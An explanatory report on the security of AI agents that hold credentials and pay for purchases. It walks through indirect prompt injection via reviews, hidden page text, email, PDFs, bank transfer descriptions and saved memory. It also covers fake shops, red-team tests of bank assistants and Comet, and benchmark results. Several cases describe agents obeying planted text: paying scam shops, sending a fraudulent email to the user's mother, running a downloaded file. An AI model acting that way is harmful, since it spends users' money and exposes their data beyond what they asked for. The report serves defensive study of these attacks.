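# Security of AI agents that hold credentials and make payments

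## How an AI agent comes to hold credentials and spend money

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a wallet, that takes several steps on a user's behalf. A chatbot can answer a question about flights, but an agent can also book one, filling in the passenger's name and paying. To do this it needs credentials, which are anything that proves a right to act, such as a password, a card number or a key. Giving an agent access to its user's money and accounts creates a security problem because the agent also routinely reads text written by strangers, in web pages, emails and product listings. A stranger whose text changes what the agent does next may be able to spend the money or get into the accounts.

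Fraudsters have long used fake shops and emails to steal people's card numbers and passwords. With agents, the attacker has to deceive software instead, and a text that deceives one agent may well work on the many others that run the same model. Companies have responded with signed payment authorisations, models trained to resist planted instructions, and limits on what a deceived agent can do. Who should bear the loss when all of these fail is partly a legal question.

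### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text, and in most current products images, and produces text. It cannot click a button or charge a card. The agent builder, the company or person who makes the agent product, therefore surrounds the model with ordinary software, which engineers call a harness, that turns the model's output into actions. Suppose a user asks an agent with a stored card to buy running shoes for at most $120. The work then goes round a loop:

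1. The harness assembles the context: all the text and images the model receives when it decides its next step, whoever wrote them. At the start, the context holds the builder's instructions, the request for shoes, descriptions of the available tools and perhaps notes from earlier tasks, such as the user's shoe size.
2. The model chooses an action. It does this by producing a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and an input, for instance the search tool and the words "running shoes".
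3. The tool carries the action out.
4. The result joins the context. It may be a list of shops, the text of a page, a screenshot or an error message. The loop then starts again, and it ends when the model produces a final answer or the harness stops it.

Buying the shoes might take a few dozen turns, and the user doesn't have to specify any of them. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) describes a similar case with email, where a chatbot helps with the wording but an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it.

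The model decides what to do, and the software around it carries out those decisions. Some developers run the two in separate computing environments, as Microsoft does in the Azure SRE Agent, which helps engineers keep cloud systems running. The model's decisions still depend on its context, and Microsoft explains in its documentation for agent developers that the model cannot reliably tell a developer's instruction from one that arrived inside data.

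### Dots and Muse

By late 2026 such agents are ordinary consumer software. In September, OpenAI launched Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that keep working after the user closes the app. On 2 December, it extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan. Forlini (2026) reported that day, in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. In one use listed in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the agent notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund claim once the user approves. Dots will soon have their own email addresses, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

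Meta released its agent, Muse, in the United States three weeks before Dots. Muse can send emails, book flights and bus tickets, reserve restaurant tables, make payments and sell a user's car. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) notes that this work requires connections to email, calendar, financial, health and smart-home apps. Muse has a free tier, and CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half. That figure covers only accounts, so the number of people who have given Muse access to a mailbox or a card could be much smaller.

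Users can add a wallet to an agent that doesn't come with one. In July 2026 the payments company MoonPay launched PayBox, a wallet for users of Claude and ChatGPT. Claude users add it from a settings menu and fill it from a bank account or with cryptocurrency. Fortune (2026) wrote that the agent is then "effectively carrying a purse of money".

### What an agent may hold

An agent can get credentials in several ways. The simplest is for the user to type them into the conversation, though OpenAI's *Customer Responsibilities in Safeguarding Financial Data* tells ChatGPT users not to do this with card numbers, security codes or PINs. More often, the user connects an account, such as mail or calendar. The service shows a consent page and then issues the agent's software an access token that lets it act for the user. If the user signs in to a website inside the agent's browser, the browser keeps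 proof of the sign-in. Developers also often put keys in a settings file that the agent's software can open.

Users may not realize that an agent able to read their mailbox can also reach accounts that nobody connected to it, because password-reset links and one-time sign-in codes often arrive by email.

What a thief could do differs a great deal from one credential to another:

- **Card number.** With the expiry date and security code, a thief can buy from online shops until the bank blocks the card, or sell the details on. Some banks demand an extra check from the cardholder, and the holder can usually dispute the charges.
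- **Password.** A thief can sign in as the user from any device, change the recovery address and lock the user out, unless the site also asks for a second proof such as a code from a phone. People reuse passwords, so the thief will try the same one elsewhere. The password to a mailbox is worth the most, because the mailbox receives the reset links for everything else.
- **Session cookie.** This is the string a website gives a browser after sign-in so that the user need not sign in again for every page. A thief who copies it into another browser appears to the site as the user, usually with no need for the password or the second proof, since the user has already supplied both. It works until the session expires or the site cancels it.
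- **Access token.** A service issues this string so that software can act on an account without the password. It normally carries a scope, for example permission to read mail but not to send it, and an expiry time. The thief gets whatever the scope allows for as long as the token lasts.
- **API key.** This is a string that identifies a paying customer to an online service when one program calls another. Many such keys have no expiry date. A thief can read the data the key opens and run up charges on the owner's account until the owner notices and revokes it.
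- **Wallet key.** This secret number controls a cryptocurrency address. A thief who has it can sign a transfer of everything at that address, and no bank stands behind the transfer to reverse it.

### Credentials the model reads and credentials software uses for it

An agent's credentials can sit in the model's context, where the model reads them as text, or outside it, where software applies them at the model's request. If a shopping agent's card number is in the builder's instructions, the model can copy it into a checkout form or into an email. When the card number is kept outside the context, the model only requests payment for the basket, and separate software attaches the card.

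DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model* argues against the first arrangement. The company sells software for running agents, so it has an interest in the matter, but its reasoning is easy to check. An agent constantly reads untrusted material, any of which can contain an instruction to send the contents of the context somewhere, and whoever receives a token that way can use it for as long as it stays valid. The security company Sophos distinguishes between keeping credentials out of the context sent to the model provider and the stricter goal of also keeping them away from the software that runs the agent. That software can leak credentials too. If it types a card number into a web form and then takes a screenshot for the model, the number ends up in the context unless something masks it.

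Both of the large consumer products keep the real card number from the agent, according to their makers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that the payment company Stripe issues a single-use card number for each Muse purchase through a service called Link, and that Meta stores passwords and card details where Muse cannot see them. Dots pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa and released in November 2026. The user registers a card in advance. Before each purchase, the user reviews the basket, the price and the card to be charged, then confirms with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network then issues a payment token, a substitute card number that works only within set limits and has its own security code and expiry date. The purchase is charged to the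 real card, but neither the agent nor the merchant receives that card's details, as Pogorelec (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes ChatGPT Wallet as the first wallet to combine hidden card details with a security check on every purchase.

Hiding a credential from the model stops an attacker from stealing it, but does much less to stop an attacker from getting the agent to use it. A model that has never seen the card number can still request a payment to the wrong shop, and one that cannot read a session cookie can still click as the signed-in user wherever that cookie works. Theft can do more harm, though, because a thief with a password or card number can use it later, elsewhere and repeatedly. An attacker who only steers the agent is limited to what the agent can do while the deception lasts.

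### The parties to a purchase

The user gives the order and owns the money. The agent builder decides what the harness permits and what it stores. The model provider is the company that runs the language model, so it receives the context on every turn of the loop. OpenAI is both builder and model provider for Dots, as Meta is for Muse. A small company that builds a shopping agent on another company's model sends its users' contexts to that company.

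The merchant sells the shoes, and may not want an agent as a customer. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that United Airlines has said it will block agents from booking tickets, and that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform. Fraud filters that merchants tuned against automated buyers may also reject an agent's legitimate order. The payment company moves the money, and can be the card network, the bank that issued the card, a processor such as Stripe, or a wallet provider such as MoonPay.

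Almost anyone who can put text in front of the agent can attack it, including a dishonest merchant. Deceiving an agent is a different problem from criminals using agents to steal cards. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) covers a September 2026 report by the security company Gambit on such thefts.

### Where an outsider's text enters

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. The attacker can enter the text into the conversation with the model (direct injection) or place it in material the agent reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a product listing (indirect injection). Indirect injection matters more for a personal agent, since normally only the user types into the conversation. Researchers measure the danger by the attack success rate, the share of test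 attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal.

The order for running shoes resembles the pitch in The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*, where the user wants wireless headphones under $150. Followed from start to finish, it lets in other people's text at almost every step:

| Step | What the agent does | Whose text joins the context |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Takes the order: running shoes, at most $120 | The user's and the builder's |
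| Search | Looks for shops and models | Any site or advertiser in the search results |
| Comparison | Opens product pages | Sellers, and customers who post reviews |
| Checkout | Fills the basket, enters the address | The shop: form labels, offers, error messages |
| Payment | Asks for approval if the product requires it, then pays | The shop and the payment company |
| Delivery | Reads the confirmation and tracks the parcel | Anyone who can send the user an email |

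An attack can come through the reviews even when the shop is honest and well run. The attacker may be a customer who posted a three-sentence review of a pair of shoes, without needing to break into anything.

Outside text can also reach an agent through tools and other agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Fortune (2025) traces to the AI company Anthropic, is a standard for agents to call outside tools and data sources. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard for agents to find and message one another. If the shoe shop runs a sales agent, its messages enter the context of the buyer's agent just as a web page would. The results of a price-comparison tool written by a stranger enter it too.

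If the $120 limit exists only as a sentence in the user's request, the model has to keep giving it priority over thousands of other sentences, most of them written by other people, until the payment goes through. A person who checks the total can catch a $300 charge, and so can payment software that enforces a ceiling regardless of the model's output. The law firm Hogan Lovells observes that some agent products keep a final human confirmation, while others are designed to be "set and forget". ChatGPT Wallet began with a check on every purchase, but OpenAI expects users to eventually let the agent handle purchases entirely, within limits they set on spending, categories or time periods.

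## How text planted by an outsider takes control of an agent

A customer who reviews a pair of running shoes can use the review to make a shopping agent spend its user's money. The attack takes four steps:

1. The attacker writes text where an agent is likely to read it. Here it is a review whose last sentence tells shopping assistants to buy the shoes from a different shop, which the attacker runs.
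2. The user's agent opens the product page, and the harness adds the page's text to the context, which already holds the user's request.
3. The model treats the reviewer's sentence as an instruction. Its next action is a request to open the other shop and buy there.
4. The tools carry out that request with the user's authority. The payment software pays as it would for any purchase, because the model's request has the same form whatever led to it.

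The attacker doesn't need to know who the victim will be, since the review stays on the page for any agent that opens it.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, named and described indirect prompt injection when the products at risk were mostly chatbots attached to search engines. They built mock assistants that could search the web and handle email, and also attacked Microsoft's Bing Chat through text hidden in pages open in the browser. One planted text told Bing Chat to learn the user's real name without raising suspicion, but didn't specify how. The chatbot asked a researcher posing as a journalist about their work, and then whether their articles appeared under a pen name. An attacker may therefore only have to state a goal, and the model will work out the steps.

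### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem since the 1990s in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a shop's website builds each database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types in the search box. In an attack called SQL injection, a visitor types a fragment of SQL, which the database then runs, and may be able to copy or alter everything stored there. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's words separately. The database treats those words as a value to look up, even if they are a valid SQL command.

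A language model has no equivalent of the blank. It receives the user's request and the shop's page as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from all of them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection may therefore never have as complete a remedy as SQL injection has. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", named it after SQL injection. In a June 2026 discussion on the forum Hacker News, *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent* (tvissers, 2026), he called the name a mistake because it suggests a fix that doesn't work for language models.

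The agent's job makes it even harder to separate instructions from data. A shopping agent has to interpret a review to learn that the shoes run small, whereas a database can store the review without interpreting it. Web pages also contain directions that the agent should follow, such as choosing a size before adding the shoes to the basket, so a builder can't just have the agent ignore every instruction on a page.

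Model providers label each part of the context as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and train models to give the user's words more authority than a web page's. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful but not a hard security boundary. An experiment in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) helps explain why. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect a text's label from the model's internal activity, using the same text under every label so that the classifiers couldn't rely on wording. They then took a passage written in the style of the model's own reasoning and labelled it as the user's. The classifiers still gave it an average probability of 85% of being the model's own reasoning, so its style had outweighed its label inside the model.

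Attacks succeeded more often when the model was more confused about the source of the text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate was 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion and 70% where they measured the most. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues removed the model's characteristic style from forged reasoning but kept the argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This supports the view that style causes the failure. The attack tests used models from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

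Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" if someone with fewer privileges can trick it into using its own on their behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and advises builders to assume that an attacker who gets text into a model's context can reach every tool the model can call.

### Where attackers plant text

Text planted on a web page can be visible, in a review or at the foot of the page where few people look, or it can be hidden from people. For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) made a fake council page about bin collections and planted six instructions in it. Four reached the model: a visible note to AI assistants, white text on a white background, text in a one-pixel element, and a block hidden by the page's styling. The software that extracted the page's text for the model ignored styling, so these four looked like the rest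 of the text. It dropped the other two, one in a comment in the page's code and one in an image's description.

Whether planted text reaches the model depends on how the harness reads the page. An agent that works from screenshots would miss white text on a white background, but it could read words inside a picture. Greshake and colleagues constructed an example image with instructions hidden in it. Some harnesses also pass the model a page's metadata, such as its title and summary for search engines, while others discard it.

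An attacker can use email to target a specific person, since anyone who knows the address can send a message. In *Stealing emails via prompt injections*, Heinzelmann and Port (2025) tested a mail program that adds an AI assistant to Google Mail. They found a way to hide instructions in a formatted email so that the model followed them even when the user did not interact with the message directly.

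Documents can hide text in the same way. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and OpenAI's Codex a PDF of a five-question algebra quiz and asked for worked answers. The PDF also contained a sixth problem, which was invisible on the page but present in the text that software extracts from the file. Both assistants noticed that the document was odd but solved the hidden problem anyway. The problem was harmless and would not have looked like an attack to a filter, yet it changed the work the assistants did.

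An attack can outlast the task in which it began if the agent saves part of it in memory. In another test by Greshake and colleagues, planted text led a mock assistant to save part of the attack in its notes. After the researchers reset it, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to look up their last conversation. Reading the notes put the instructions back into its context, and it started following them again, though they only made it talk like a pirate. A shopping agent that saves notes about its user, such as their shoe size, could in the same way save the attacker's shop as the user's favourite.

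### The two-cent transfer to a bunq customer

Banks let anyone who sends money attach a short description, which appears in the recipient's transaction history. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes how the security company Blue41 used this field to attack the AI assistant of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent €0.02 to a target account, with the planted text in the description. When the customer opened the app and asked to see recent transactions, the assistant fetched the records, the description entered the context with them, and the model followed the planted text.

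The assistant then showed the customer a fake request to sign in again. The request appeared inside the bank's own app and could mention the customer's real transactions, whereas a phishing email has to imitate a bank. bunq's existing filters against prompt injection caught a crude attempt but missed one that Vissers and Van hamme had worded to resemble ordinary transaction data.

The assistant did not move any money in the demonstration. To profit, an attacker would have needed the customer to respond to the fake request. bunq's *Meet Finn, your personal assistant* describes an assistant that answers questions about accounts and spending, and does not mention making payments. Blue41 does not name the assistant it tested or say explicitly whether that assistant could make payments. Blue41 sells monitoring for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but it reports that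 it checked the bank's fixes and that they worked.

A Forcepoint security researcher, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, calls a browser AI that can only summarize "low-risk". That is reasonable when the AI is summarizing a news article, but the bunq test is a counterexample for assistants whose answers people have good reason to trust.

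Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a second bank's assistant, which had more power because it could add payees for business customers. Its chat window also ran any program code that appeared in the assistant's answers, an old web vulnerability called cross-site scripting. The testers hid instructions and code as white text in a PDF invoice. When a customer uploaded the invoice and asked the assistant to add the payee, the code ran inside the customer's signed-in banking session. In the demonstration, the code only retrieved an email address. Positive Security judged that the bank's extra sign-in checks were the only remaining barrier to emptying the account.

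The testers also delivered the code through the descriptions of two one-cent transfers. That result is weaker because they repeated some of the instructions in their own question to the assistant. The bank fixed the flaw two days after they reported it.

### Three conditions for theft, and a payment that needs no theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

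- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads untrusted content.
- It can communicate with the outside in a way that could carry the data off.

Many ordinary functions satisfy the last condition. If an agent can open web addresses, planted text can direct it to put the user's data into an address on the attacker's server and open that address. The server records every address requested from it. Data can also be sent this way when an image loads or the user clicks a link.

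A 2025 demonstration by PromptArmor, which Willison describes, met all three conditions. PromptArmor put the attack's instructions in one-pixel type on a web page that offered programmers an integration guide. Google's coding tool Antigravity read the page, gathered credentials and code from the user's workspace, and sent them out by opening a malicious site in its browser.

The agent buying running shoes also meets the conditions. It knows the delivery address and may be able to read the mailbox, it reads pages written by sellers and reviewers, and it opens websites and fills in forms. Removing any one of these abilities would prevent the theft, but the agent needs all of them to do its work. If it could send nothing to outsiders, it could not tell the shop where to deliver the shoes. A wallet can hide the card number from the agent, but the address and any mail it can read would still be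 exposed.

An attacker who wants money may not need any private data. Suppose an agent has no access to mail, passwords or the card number, and holds only a payment token that is good for one purchase of up to $120. A planted review sends the agent to the attacker's shop, which charges $110 and ships nothing. The shop receives only the name and address that any shop would need, and the charge is within the token's limit. Tying the token to one merchant would help only if someone other than the manipulated model chose the merchant.

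Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a similar live page in a survey published in March 2026. The page, on a site posing as a runners' blog, offered a shoe called the Speedster Prototype for $45. Text positioned off the screen described buying it immediately by credit card as a critical test that the agent had to pass. A $120 spending limit would not have stopped the purchase. Text on another page urged agents to donate through a Stripe payment link, and text on two more sites directed them to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Willison's conditions concern data theft, so a builder who used them as a complete safety check could approve an agent that strangers can induce to spend money.

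### Planted text on live websites

Unit 42 describes 12 live cases in detail and counts 22 techniques for hiding or wording planted text. One page, a scam advertisement for military glasses, contained 24 attempts to make an automated ad reviewer approve it. Most planted text was written for less serious purposes. The largest group, 28.6%, was meant to make a model produce irrelevant output, such as a recipe, while attempts to cause an unauthorized payment made up 6.2%. These figures cover all attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which the advertisement's text worked on an ad reviewer in actual use.

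Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) found similar results in a larger search, reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They examined 1.2 billion web addresses and records from two services that scan internet-connected servers, and confirmed about 15,400 planted instructions on 11,700 pages. The most common instruction was for models to return random numbers. Many instructions came from site owners who wanted to keep AI systems from using their content or to find out whether a visitor was a bot. In the general web crawl, site operators had planted 81% of the instructions, and only 220 were in comments and other user posts, where an attack through a shoe review would appear.

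About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, and some harnesses discard those parts before the model sees them. Khodayari and colleagues also had 13 models summarize pages with planted instructions. Smaller models reading plain text followed the instructions most often, in up to 8% of trials. When the pages kept their structure, the rate fell to about 1% or less.

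The search started from nearly 4,000 known attack phrases, so it would have missed text written to blend in, like the text in the bunq transfer. Searching by phrase also picks up harmless pages. When Google scanned the public web for planted instructions in April 2026, many of its early matches were research papers and articles about prompt injection. Some of the more recent finds target payments directly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports on two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented in 2026, one of them a payment scam posing as software documentation.

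## Fake shops and payment forms that deceive agents

Unit 42 and Zscaler found payment scams on live websites, with instructions for agents hidden where people won't see them. A dishonest shop can deceive an agent without hidden instructions. If the shop looks real enough, an agent doing exactly what its user asked may pay for running shoes that the shop will never send.

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a fake shop that reached the top of Google's search results through a paid advertisement. Shoppers looking for a television on wheels who clicked the advert landed on a store using the name of the supermarket chain ALDI, which does not sell such a television. The store falsely claimed that stock was scarce and displayed trust seals that no organisation had issued.

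Planted instructions and plain deception need different remedies. A filter that searches pages for instructions would find none in the fake ALDI store, and a model trained to ignore commands from web pages could still mistake the store for a real one. The agent, or software around it, has to identify the seller. But identifying the seller would do little against a review on an honest shop's page that tells the agent to email the user's address to a stranger. Some attacks combine planted instructions with deception.

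### The invented refrigerator

Li, Zhou and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (February 2025). They invented an "AI-Enhanced German Refrigerator", a product obscure enough that real shoppers were unlikely to come across it. They registered a domain, wrote a website with specifications and a privacy notice, and added a form that requested card details in return for the full technical documentation. They also posted about the refrigerator on Reddit, with a link. Their main target was Computer Use, Anthropic's computer-operating agent, and they put an address and a card number in its context.

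The agent entered the card details in all 10 trials when it reached the site through a Reddit post, but in none of the 10 when the researchers sent it straight there.

The site was the same both times, so the agent's caution depended on how it got there. Li and colleagues conclude that agents trust established platforms and extend this trust to links on them, although anyone can post a link on Reddit. That is plausible, but sending the agent directly to the site removed both Reddit's reputation and the post's instruction to visit the site and complete the user's request there. Testing a Reddit link without the instruction, or the same instruction on an unknown website, would have separated the two effects. The researchers also tried different posts, and the plainest ones, with no pictures and little justification for the visit, worked best.

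Ten trials per condition are enough to establish that the route made a difference. The 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 10 is 69% to 100%, and for 0 out of 10 it is 0% to 31%. But the trials through Reddit all used one post and one website, so they are weak evidence about other shops. They also started with the agent already at the post, because the researchers did not want to flood popular forums with fake advertisements. The 100% rate therefore does not account for how often a shopping agent would find such a post by itself.

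Li and colleagues used the same method to make the agent download a file. The user wanted a VPN client, a program for private internet connections, and the Reddit post led to a website that the researchers had deliberately made look suspicious. The agent downloaded and ran the file in all 10 trials. In another test, the agent had the user's email login, and the website gave it a draft message asking the user's mother for money or card details. The agent sent the message in all 10 trials. The email test is a clear case of an agent obeying planted instructions, because no user had asked for an email to their mother, whereas someone looking for a refrigerator or a VPN might want what the site offers.

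Li and colleagues respond to the objection that people also fall for phishing by arguing that most people would easily recognise their attacks, but they did not test any people. They argue more convincingly that a filter that examines only the agent's output cannot tell a correct payment from a harmful one, because the agent types in the same card number whether the form belongs to the shop the user wants or to a scammer.

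### Comet at a fake Walmart

In August 2025 the security company Guardio used a fake shop with no planted instructions to test Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet's agent can click, type and fill in forms for the user. Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes how the testers used a website-building tool to make a "Walmart" store from a single prompt, then opened it in Comet and typed "Buy me an Apple Watch."

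Comet found the watch, put it in the basket and filled in the address and card details saved in the browser, without asking for confirmation. Guardio says that many clues showed the store did not belong to Walmart, but the assistant was only looking for what it needed to complete the purchase. Google Safe Browsing, the browser's built-in list of dangerous sites, gave no warning. Wu and colleagues cite research in which Safe Browsing flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites, after an average delay of 4.5 days.

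Guardio ran the test several times. Comet sometimes refused because it found the site suspicious, sometimes asked the user to complete the checkout, and sometimes completed the purchase itself. Guardio doesn't report how often each outcome occurred, so a failure rate can't be calculated. The Hacker News (2025) describes the browser as "only stopping occasionally", which suggests that completed purchases were more common.

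The test was also somewhat favourable to the scammer, because the testers had already opened the fake shop, as a person might after clicking an advertisement. Comet could reasonably have treated the shop as the user's choice. But Comet gave away a reusable card number. With the single-use numbers that Muse's payments rely on, a real thief would have got the price of the watch but couldn't have used the number elsewhere.

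Guardio also sent Comet's user a fake email from an investment manager at the bank Wells Fargo. It came from a new address at a public email service and linked to a real phishing page that had been online for several days. Comet listed the email as a task from the bank, opened the link and treated the sign-in page as genuine. According to Guardio, Comet then prompted the user to enter their login details and helped fill in the form, although some press coverage suggested that it entered them by itself. This was dangerous because the user never saw the sender's address and had to rely on Comet to judge whether the page was real.

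Perplexity had not publicly responded to these tests when CyberInsider covered them, and it does not seem to have described any changes concerning fake shops since. Before launching Comet, it hired the security company Trail of Bits, whose testers used four prompt injection techniques to extract private information from a user's Gmail. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) notes that Perplexity has published how it addressed the findings. Those findings concern planted instructions, so fixing them would not necessarily help Comet recognise a fake Walmart shop. Amazon (2025) cited press coverage of Comet's vulnerability to phishing and scams in its October cease-and-desist letter to Perplexity.

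By March 2026 Comet could recognise a crude phishing page, but an attacker who kept revising the page could soon get past this protection. Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering* describes a fake pet shop where the user wanted to sign in and claim a refund. Comet warned that the first version looked like phishing. Guardio's software then revised the page automatically, and Comet entered the login details it held into the fourth version, less than four minutes after the start. Researchers call this an adaptive attack, because it is revised against the particular defence it faces, and a scammer needs only one version to work. Guardio reports only one such run, and it sells protection against scams.

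### A false software library and a false DeBank

In July 2026, Zscaler documented two campaigns that planted instructions for AI agents on fake websites. ThreatLabz, the company's research team, found the first on a site posing as the documentation for a Python library (a package of ready-made code). The operators had filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for help with a programming error might find it. They claimed, in off-screen text and in a block of page code meant for search engines, that the error would go away once the developer bought a $3 licence. The agent could pay by card through a Stripe link or send about the same amount in cryptocurrency. An agent that paid in cryptocurrency received a fake licence key.

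People who opened the page saw the same payment options, so the site was also an ordinary scam aimed at human programmers. ThreatLabz traced it to an account on the code-sharing site GitHub that had ten projects, each linked to a similar website. One of those sites poses as a runners' blog, as did the page where Unit 42 found the Speedster Prototype. ThreatLabz does not connect the two. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Zscaler's Amit Banker suggested that the operators may have chosen sums of $1 to $5 to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

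To test the site, ThreatLabz built an agent that could browse and pay, and ran it with 26 language models in an isolated environment with no real money. Four models made the payment: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.2 and 3.3. The agent had no spending limit and nobody to approve its purchases, and ThreatLabz instructed it to choose which tools to use. All four models are well behind the newest ones of late 2026. Four out of 26 is the share of models that paid, so it doesn't measure how likely a given user's agent is to pay.

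The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at an address ending in "auction". Its hidden text told models to treat the site as the official DeBank and rank it first in searches. ThreatLabz asked the same 26 models which sites were trustworthy, and the answers depended on what else was in the context:

- With the real DeBank site available for comparison, no model accepted the fake.
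- With other web pages but without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted it.
- With the fake site alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it.

The real site therefore seems to have been a good defence, at least for these models and this imitation.

ThreatLabz did not establish that either campaign had a victim. The cryptocurrency wallet in the false documentation had received payments, but they were larger than the site requested, and ThreatLabz suspects that they came from earlier scams. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in an incident database, states that the campaigns caused financial losses. That claim goes beyond ThreatLabz's evidence, and the entry's text is labelled as AI-generated. Some agents may still have paid, since card payments through Stripe would not appear in the wallet's record.

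### Chatbots that recommend cloned shops

To pay a fake shop, an agent must first choose it, and chatbots have already recommended fake shops to human shoppers. National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, an official British warning from June 2026, describes how ChatGPT and other AI search tools recommended cloned retail websites that took payment for goods that never arrived. Ask Silver, the scam-checking company that found the clones, says AI recommendations brought them hundreds of visitors a day, but does not say how many of those visitors paid.

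Several clones imitated Russell & Bromley, a British shoe retailer. An Ask Silver employee quoted by TechSpot said the retailer had gone into administration in January 2026 and become part of Next, so it no longer had an official website, though people still searched for it. This made the clones harder to expose. The models in ThreatLabz's test rejected the fake DeBank site whenever they could compare it with the real one, but a shopping agent looking for Russell & Bromley would have found no real site to compare with the clones.

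National Trading Standards says that criminals "poisoned" the models by putting malicious documents into their training data. It cites research on how few documents such an attack needs, but gives no evidence that anyone did this for the cloned shops. ChatGPT also searches the live web, so it could have found the clones as any search engine would. The cause matters because a company can remove a website from its search results far more easily than something a model learned in training.

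At least one person has lost money in this way. In *I got scammed out of $150 shopping via ChatGPT*, published by Tom's Guide, the journalist Amanda Caswell describes ordering a swimsuit and shorts from what looked like a popular brand's official site. The order never came, and the real company had no record of it. OpenAI told the magazine it knew of "a small number of potentially deceptive sites" in shopping results and had taken action against those it had found. The security company F-Secure got a similar result when its tester described a sweater from a scam advertisement to ChatGPT's shopping feature, although the tester also gave part of the shop's name.

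Caswell personally visited the shop's site and placed the order, but noticed only afterwards that the site had no contact page. When an agent recommends the shop and fills the basket, the user has fewer chances to notice such warning signs. The user might see only a final approval screen with the right product at a believable price.

### Agents on scam sites in 2026

Several research groups built fraudulent websites in 2026 to measure how agents behave. *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* (2026) reports tests of twelve models on sites with no planted instructions or hidden text. The sites could obtain sensitive data even from agents told not to share it. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) added misleading advertisements and redirects to other domains to existing test shops. The agents were highly susceptible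 to several of these tricks, and warnings in their instructions often did not help.

Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, sent agents holding a user's card details, password and social security number to 91 scam sites, some with planted instructions. Without guidance about privacy, the four models they tested gave away such data in 54.5% to 93.1% of sessions. When the researchers told the agents to stop and consider whether the site was safe before submitting a form, the average fell from 72.7% to 49.4%. Even with this instruction, agents that had called a site suspicious submitted the data 35.9% of the time.

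Those four models were small or already old by the end of the year. The most recent results come from *ScamWorld*, which Wu and colleagues published in November 2026. They rebuilt 363 reported scam sites as working copies and gave agents ordinary tasks on them, such as booking a rental or downloading a program. The copies contained no instructions aimed at agents. Each showed at least one sign of fraud before the point where the agent would pay or hand over data. An agent that went ahead counted as deceived, whatever it said about the site.

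| Model | Deceived, all scams | Deceived, goods that never arrive | Deceived, phishing for credentials | Identified the scam when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 16% | 6% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 24% | 8% | 88% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 27% | 8% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 36% | 10% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 33% | 4% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 49% | 8% | 98% |

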